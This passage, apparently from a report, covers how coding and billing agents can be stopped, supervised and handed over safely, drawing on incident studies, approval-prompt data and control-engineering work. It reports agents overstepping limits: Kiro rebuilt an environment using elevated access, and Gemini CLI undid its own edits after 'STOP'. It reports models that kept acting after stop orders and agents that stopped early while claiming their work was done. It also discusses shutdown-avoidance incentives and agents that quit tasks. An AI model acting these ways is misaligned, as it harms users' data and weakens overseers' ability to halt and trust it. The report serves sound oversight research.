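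The study describes how checkpoints fail, though the researchers say it isn't an argument against them. An agent may skip a checkpoint, a company may not have put one before the operation that matters, or the person approving requests may stop reading them. An agent may also inherit the authority that a checkpoint was meant to test. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

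### What people find when they step in

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses bug reports to reconstruct 30 episodes involving Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In each one, the agent or its controls did something the user did not expect. Bug reports often describe what the user saw or tried, which news reports seldom do.

No report described a user noticing the problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in 9 episodes, afterwards but before it had further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. This is partly because Yan included only episodes with a consequential action or a consequential change in the agent's controls, and users who spot a bad command and refuse it have little reason to file a bug report.

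Users who tried to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the other 8, users did not try or the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The user wanted the agent to do nothing further. It stopped editing but chose its own fallback, which was to run a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

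Even when the agent has stopped, the person may not know what it did. In one Codex episode, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already made the change, and a retry duplicated the work. In another, a user finished a task, but after two restarts the program showed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it because doing so might have repeated work with real effects.

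A backup can also contain the agent's errors. One Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project's subfolders. The program loaded them only when the agent opened files with one tool, so edits made with other commands bypassed the rules. One such edit corrupted a file, and the corruption reached the backups before anyone noticed, so restoring the backup brought the corruption back.

In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control worked as its developers had built it, but the user could not see what it covered. Only 3 involved a broken control. In three episodes, the lack of visibility blocked something the user wanted. Because of a hidden setting, Codex Desktop refused deletions that the user had authorised. The user had also told it never to ask for approval, so it showed no prompt that would have let them overrule the refusal. A fallback to human approval can't work if an earlier setting stops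 the agent from asking.

Yan worked alone, did not do a planned check of the coding's consistency, and was still finding new kinds of defect when the search ended. The episodes are useful examples of what a person may face, but they can't show which problems are common.

### From automatic running to approving each step

The most common way to lower an agent's autonomy partway through a task is probably to have a person approve each action. Claude Code does this after its classifier repeatedly blocks actions, if a user is present. The fallback depends on the user reading the approval prompts.

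Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so these numbers alone don't show that users are careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

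The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted people all day.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also published the results to support making automatic review the default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

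Users do have one advantage over the classifier, because they know what they meant. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who reads the approval prompt properly can correct that mistake.

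Approval prompts often make it hard for users to review an agent's actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

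Careful people skip these checks as well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to make people check. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

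### How experienced users supervise agents

Users may stop reading prompts because they have found another way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code sessions from before automatic review existed. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

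Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical because experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. The increase in interruptions could also be partly mechanical, since users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead.

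Safety seems to be a small part of why users interrupt agents. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions are still valuable supervision, and they suggest that many users are following the work.

If so, a sudden switch to approving each step may replace a form of oversight that experienced users are good at with one they are bad at. It also leaves users without context. To judge whether an agent should run its thirty-first command, they may need to know what the first thirty did.

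### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the attention, critical judgement and task knowledge that good oversight requires, because people exercise them less. Agents also demand more of people than earlier software did. A user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it.

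They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers train models on those approvals, the models will produce more such plans, which makes careful review even less likely.

This position paper draws only on other people's experiments. It argues that people become fatigued over hours and lose skill over months or years. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the claim about fatigue well. The evidence for lost skill is weaker for people who supervise agents, because it comes largely from older kinds of automation and from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot.

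People can also catch many errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 11 necessary actions and 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took about eight seconds per decision on average.

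Most participants in Yan's study allowed a harmless phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the unwanted actions overall and 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's testers. The tasks were also simpler. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after a month of such prompts.

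A company should not assume that people will read prompts carefully just because there are fewer of them. Some participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything bad. Yan did not assign all the participants at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

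The way a system asks seems to matter more. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error. Even so, people thought to be too worn down to object often do object when they see a whole piece of work in terms they understand.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. The interruption figures suggest that people are already adapting somewhat, but the test with dangerous commands suggests that this has not made them good at approving individual steps.

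Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's test did. This would let a company measure its own catch rate instead of relying on someone else's, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge employees.

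### What a handover should contain

Suppose the billing agent halts at midnight, partway through its ninth batch. It has cancelled 30 old charges and sent a thirty-first cancellation, but received no confirmation of the last one. Invoices go out at 06:00. With only a message such as "Task interrupted, please review", the on-call engineer would have to reconstruct all of this. A usable handover would contain six things.

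| Item | What the engineer needs to know |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | It moved 400 customers to the new service, then cancelled the old charges of 30 more |
| What is pending | New charges for those 30, and the migration of 569 customers who still have their old charges |
| What is in doubt | Whether customer 431 still has an old charge |
| What gets worse with time | At 06:00, 30 or 31 customers will be missing from the invoices, and saved amounts may go out of date as customers change their plans |
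| What the engineer can undo | The 30 cancellations, using the saved amounts and dates and the credential for the old service |
| The deadline | The repair must be complete by 06:00, so the engineer has to start by 05:15 |

The deadline needs the most thought, because the time at which harm begins is not the time by which someone must respond. If the engineer needs 25 minutes to understand the problem and 20 to repair it, they have to start by 05:15. If the on-call engineer can take up to 30 minutes to answer, the message has to go out by 04:45:

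latest time to send = time harm begins − (time to answer + time to understand + time to repair).

This resembles the driving researchers' time budget, plus the time it takes to reach the person. If the agent halts at 05:30, the engineer can't finish in time, and the message should make that clear. The engineer might then postpone the invoices, which would be easier than rushing the repair.

The items on doubt and reversibility guard against different mistakes. If the handover listed customer 431 as cancelled, the engineer might restore a charge that still exists. Some actions cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

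The engineer also needs to know why the agent stopped and which credentials still work, because both affect which repair to choose. For example, if a monitor found wrong amounts in the new charges, restoring the 30 old charges is the better repair.

The agent should not be the only source for any of this. It may have lost the tool it needs to check its work, or describe a step as complete because it intended to complete it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. For the billing migration, a separate program could compile the lists from the two services' own records and flag anything it cannot confirm. The full log should be available, but the engineer should not have to read it before acting.

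The agent can also propose a repair in the handover, and the results on plans and prompts suggest presenting it as a single plan. A plan listing the 30 customers, with their old and new amounts side by side, would let the engineer spot a wrong amount and approve or reject the whole repair. Thirty separate requests to create a charge would make it easy for the engineer to approve them without checking.

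Yan similarly suggests, based on the coding episodes, that an interface should show what the agent left behind when it was stopped and, before the user presses "Continue", what it is about to repeat. Yan presents these as requirements to test, and a company would need to test its handover format too. It could include one unconfirmed cancellation in a small test batch, give the handover message to an engineer who has not followed the migration, and see whether the engineer checks the affected customer before restoring the charge.

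## Choosing between stopping, finishing and handing over

Suppose the billing agent loses its monitor while 30 customers have no charge in either service. It could stop at once, repair the batch and then stop, or hand the work to an engineer. Stopping at once makes sense if those customers can wait. Repairing the batch requires working tools and an agent that is probably not at fault, and handing over requires an engineer who can act in time. Control engineers face a similar choice and settle most of it before anything goes wrong.

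### Switching while the backup still works

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a way to safely use a sophisticated but unproven controller. Engineers pair it with a simple, verified backup controller. A decision program passes on the sophisticated controller's commands as long as the backup could still return the system to safety. If a command would make that impossible, the backup takes over.

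The states from which the backup can still bring the system to safety form its recoverable region, R. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command and w a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If f(x, u, w) is the state that follows, the rule is:

accept u only if f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every disturbance w that could occur.

The next state must be safe in itself and also allow the agent to stay safe afterwards. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away has not hit anything yet, but it needs almost 50 metres to stop even under hard braking.

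*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) explains the idea with a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. Engineers calculate how far the rod can lean, and where the cart can be, before the rod is bound to fall, then set a tighter limit. The unproven controller is in charge within the tighter limit, and the backup takes over as soon as the rod or cart crosses it, while there is still room to recover.

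In another of Crenshaw's examples, a model car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, but the complex controller may drive it only while it is at least 0.75 metres away. The extra 0.25 metres allows for an error of that size in the software's estimate of the car's position.

Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a command is safe to execute if the backup can cope with the result. The decision program therefore doesn't have to judge whether the command is correct, which Sha says is often impossible when the controller is complex. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses simpler rules Boeing developed for the 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

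Building a verified backup can be very hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by always keeping a checked plan in reserve:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that can safely continue indefinitely.
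3. The decision program checks the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision program replaces a plan only with another safe one. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty or the check takes too long. This guarantee depends on the decision program being correct and having an accurate model of the system.

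Two simulated F-16s collided when neural networks alone steered their group. With stored plans, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while keeping 1,500 feet apart. These aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a plan could instead end with each one flying in its own circle until a person can intervene.

### Checking for a fallback before each step

For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check, before each step that changes something, that a fallback will exist after it. The disturbances that matter most are the losses described earlier, such as an expired credential or a crashed monitor. If L is the list of losses that the designers want to survive, the rule becomes:

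allow a step only if, for every loss in L, some fallback would still work after the step.

A fallback works if it has the tools and credentials it needs, does not depend on whatever has failed, and can finish before serious harm begins. A program outside the agent should check these conditions, since the agent may be wrong about its own situation.

Suppose the billing agent is about to cancel the first charge in a batch. If one credential expires, the agent can still repair the batch with the other, and if someone halts the agent, a separate recovery program can restore the old charges. But the plan doesn't cover losing both credentials at once. If a single login service issues both, its failure would disable them together, so it counts as one loss and belongs on the list. The check should then refuse the step until the company gives the recovery program access that doesn't depend on that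 service.

A system can recover from more states when it has two possible repairs instead of one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies this to Simplex by giving the system several backup controllers that cover different states. In three test runs, these controllers kept the system within 1 metre of its path and intervened only about once per run, for at most about a second.

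The check also has to cover more than the next step. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command would leave a vehicle able to complete its later checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Similarly, the billing agent should not start a ten-minute batch if both credentials expire in eight minutes. It could safely cancel the first charge, but the credentials would expire with 24 customers on neither service.

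A step can be recoverable even if it can't be reversed. For example, an agent can't unsend an invoice, but if the invoice is correct, the resulting state is acceptable. An incorrect invoice may leave no acceptable state to return to, so invoices should be checked before they are sent.

Simplex doesn't fully carry over to agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on language models fail by reasoning badly and by breaking the rules for using tools, and describes adapting such safety methods to them as an open question. Nobody can model everything a billing service might do as well as engineers can model a pendulum with equations. The fallback check covers only the losses on its list, and it would not detect that the agent is copying wrong amounts.

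The principle of limiting an unproven system's authority does carry over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that use machine learning, still recommends Simplex because it gives the learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

### Ranking the places to stop

Designers need a way to rank fallbacks when more than one would work. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because a vehicle can lose different abilities. As mentioned earlier, it also proposes judging a stop by its frequency, its risk and how quickly someone resolves it.

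The same criteria apply to agents. The figures below are invented, for a company that runs billing migrations all year.

| Where the agent stops | Stops per year | Cost per hour | Hours until resolved | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between batches | 40 | $1 | 5 | $200 |
| With 30 customers on neither service, waiting for an engineer | 10 | $60 | 5 | $3,000 |
| With 30 customers on neither service, repaired by a recovery program | 10 | $60 | 0.1 | $60 |

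In this example, stopping between batches is the safest fallback but not the cheapest. A recovery program that repairs an unfinished batch within six minutes costs less over the year than harmless pauses that last for hours. The yearly cost also depends on how often the agent pauses. If the designers let it pause at the slightest doubt because each pause costs almost nothing, the total could grow without anyone noticing.

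A handover is also a fallback, and it needs its own fallback. For remote driving, Brettin and colleagues would require a dedicated system in the car that can perform the minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection fails. That system has to work in places that the car's main system could not handle, so remote drivers could not take cars everywhere. The researchers suggest exceptions might be justified in emergencies, such as when someone is in immediate danger.

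Suppose an engineer takes over the unfinished batch and loses their connection after creating 12 of the 30 missing charges. The recovery program can finish the repair only if the engineer's changes are in the same record as the agent's. Otherwise it may restore old charges for customers who already have new ones.

### What a halt costs and what a repair risks

The choice between stopping and repairing depends on the cost of waiting and the chance that the agent is faulty. Suppose the company loses $2 an hour for each of the 30 customers without a charge, and an engineer will need five hours to reach and repair the batch. Stopping would then cost 30 × $2 × 5 = $300.

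The agent could repair the batch within minutes. But if it is faulty, it could create wrong charges for hundreds of customers, at a cost of $50,000. If p is the probability that it is faulty, letting it make the repair is better only when

p × $50,000 < $300,

which means that p must be below 0.6%.

That standard is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 0.6%, the company would need about 500 consecutive repairs without a fault, in similar conditions. Few companies will have seen that many repairs in a situation they try to avoid. When a halt would do little harm and a faulty agent could do a lot of damage, stopping is usually right.

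Limiting what the repair can do is an easier way to change the result than proving the agent is reliable. If the agent can only restore old charges at the amounts the old service had on record, a faulty repair might cost at most $1,500. The repair would then be the better choice if the chance of a fault is below 20%.

The cost of waiting can also change the result. If a missing charge cuts off each customer's phone and the harm is $200 an hour per customer, the same five-hour halt costs $30,000. With the original $50,000 still at risk, letting the agent make the repair would then be better unless the chance of a fault exceeded 60%.

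The company could also wake an engineer. Suppose the call-out costs $100 and the engineer repairs the batch in an hour, during which the missing charges cost $60. A tired engineer might have a 1% chance of making a $5,000 mistake, which adds an expected $50. The total is $210, so waking the engineer is better than waiting five hours. If the chance of a fault is above 0.42%, it is also better than letting the agent make the repair.

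These calculations compare average costs, which can hide a rare disaster. A small company that could not survive a $50,000 loss might sensibly refuse the agent's repair even if a fault were much less likely. They also weigh a dollar lost by the company the same as one lost by a customer, who never agreed to the risk.

### How the reason for the halt changes the answer

The chance that the agent is faulty depends heavily on why it halted. In the table, waiting for an engineer costs $300 in every case, and a faulty repair costs $50,000. The probabilities are again invented.

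| Reason for the halt | Chance that the agent is faulty | Expected cost of letting it repair the batch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's server lost power | 0.1% | $50 | Repair the batch, then stop |
| The credential for the new service expired on schedule | 0.2% | $100 | Restore the old charges, then stop |
| Someone ordered a halt without giving a reason | 5% | $2,500 | Stop now |
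| The monitor found wrong amounts | 50% | $25,000 | Stop now |
| An attacker controls the agent | Almost 100% | About $50,000 | Stop now and revoke its access |

The batch is in the same state each time, with 30 customers on neither service. A rule based only on how much damage an unfinished batch causes would treat these cases alike, as would a rule to always stop.

Even an unreliable alarm can justify stopping. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is faulty, and the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of faulty agents and 1% of healthy ones. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is

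(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

More than nine in ten alarms would be false. Stopping would still be much better, because it costs $300, while letting the agent repair the batch would cost about $4,100 on average.

The company may not know at first why the monitor failed. A power loss is not evidence about the agent, but a crash while the monitor was checking the agent's last action might be. Until the company knows the cause, it should use the higher estimate of the probability that the agent is misbehaving.

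### An excuse not to stop

The most serious objection to letting an agent finish is that it gives the agent an excuse not to stop, since at almost any point in a long task something is unfinished. The billing agent could treat one customer, one batch or the entire migration as the unit it has to complete. If it has to estimate its own chance of being faulty, the estimate will be least reliable when it is faulty, because an agent that is copying wrong amounts usually hasn't detected the error.

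An immediate stop is also easy to check, because any action the agent takes after the order means something has gone wrong. If the agent is allowed to make things safe first, its operator has to work out whether each further action serves that purpose. In Munirathinam's tests, several models carried on after being told to stop, even though there was nothing to make safe. An agent with permission to make things safe could do the same and appear to be following the rules.

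Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a system built to achieve a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Rewarding it for shutting down can lead it to try to get people to press the shutdown button. They studied ways to make a system indifferent to the button, but found none that met all their requirements. Letting an agent complete valuable work after a stop order could bring back some of the incentive to delay shutdown.

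"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards. If people often interrupt such an agent, it may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. The paper shows that some learning methods can prevent this and that others can do so with a small change. These results concern simplified learning agents, so they do not guarantee that an agent built on a language model will stop.

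Their definition of an interruption is useful here, though, because it covers more than switching the agent off. The operator temporarily replaces the agent's choices with a different set of rules, which can lead the agent out of a dangerous situation. The agent does not control what those rules are or when they end.

### Deciding the last steps in advance

Designers can answer much of the objection in the same way, by choosing the final steps before the task begins and having a different program carry them out. For the billing agent, a stop order could work like this:

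1. The agent immediately loses its access to both billing services.
2. A recovery program with its own credential compares the current batch with the two services' records.
3. It restores cancelled charges for customers who have no new charge, using the amounts and dates that the old service had on record.
4. After ten minutes, its credential expires and an engineer receives a list of anything it could not repair.

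If an attacker may have reached the recovery program or its records, a separate emergency command can skip the recovery and block everything.

The agent now gains nothing by claiming to be in the middle of something, because it takes no part in the recovery. Any action it takes after the order is still a clear failure. Repairing the batch is also safer now when the monitor has found wrong amounts, because the $50,000 risk came from letting a possibly faulty agent continue, and the recovery program doesn't use the agent or the amounts it copied.

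The recovery program can still restore a charge wrongly if the customer has changed or cancelled their plan, so it has to check for this first. Some tasks also have no fixed set of final steps. For example, nobody can list in advance what would make a half-written computer program safe to leave. For these tasks, it is better to keep the changes separate until they are finished, so that simply stopping leaves the real files untouched.

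Someone also needs the authority to give the order, and has to give it soon enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to analyse how AI developers oversee coding agents inside their own companies. The public documents it examines name a role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to restrict that deployment or pause the agent. Companies may have assigned these roles internally without publishing them.

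Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a correct intervention can come too late to work, and they question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. In 30 minutes, the billing agent would complete three batches. If it were copying wrong amounts, another 150 customers would receive wrong charges before the order to stop came.

### What the rules and developers ask for

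Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt it. The stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This requires more than cutting the power, but the article does not define a safe state. A recovery program that runs after the stop order would fit the wording well.

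The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The billing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the law would leave it to its owner to decide what a safe state means.

Some developers also train their models on when to abandon a task. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task instead of abandoning it partway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than one that is completed or never started. It also warns against actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if someone asks for them. If Claude declines part of a task, Anthropic wants it to be open about what it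 has not done, though it need not always explain why.

The advice about unfinished tasks applies when Claude itself has doubts. It does not permit Claude to ignore a person who orders it to stop, and Anthropic separately asks Claude in the constitution not to undermine legitimate human efforts to pause or shut it down. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, which is a good reason to enforce the final steps from outside the model.

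### Agents that decide to stop by themselves

An agent may also have to decide for itself whether to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated tasks involving things like bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but the agent can't be sure which person the user means.

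Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied a lot between models:

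| Model | Safety without quitting | Safety with explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

This is good evidence that stopping often helps when an agent does not know enough to act safely. Without the option to quit, GPT-5 was already much safer than the other models, so newer models may benefit less from having it. The average loss of helpfulness was small partly because the tasks were difficult. Even without the option to quit, the models averaged only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so quitting could not lower their scores much.

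The scores do not distinguish agents that quit before changing anything from those that quit halfway. An agent that asks which Alice Smith the user means has usually left nothing half-done. The billing agent could follow the same instructions by checking for missing information before each batch, but partway through a batch, "quit if you cannot rule out harm" does not help it decide, because quitting then also causes harm.

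An agent can also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a program that decides whether an agent may declare its task complete. The agent must submit a certificate that links every part of its answer to a recorded tool result. The program checks that each result exists, succeeded and concerns the right person and dates, then repeats any calculation. If a check fails, the agent must continue.

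Liu compared this program with an existing controller on simulated data tasks. When agents started from checkpoints where the work was incomplete, they stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs under the existing controller and in none under the new program. Agents under the new program also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, and each run cost about a quarter of a cent more.

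A language model that reviewed the full record worked less well. It let agents stop too early in 18 of the 66 incomplete runs and wrongly blocked them from finishing in 21 of 66 runs where the work was done.

In Liu's program, the agent continues by default and needs permission to stop, which reverses the usual assumption. That was reasonable for these tasks, in which agents looked up and combined simulated data and had a limited number of attempts. For an agent that changes real records, a failed check should not automatically lead to more changes. The program can also confirm only that an answer matches the recorded evidence, so it would miss false data returned by a tool.

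A similar check would help the billing agent stop between batches. Before the agent reports a batch as complete, a program could confirm from both services' records that each of the 50 customers has exactly one charge. If three customers have none, the program should give their names to whoever is responsible for the repair, and the agent should not begin the next batch.
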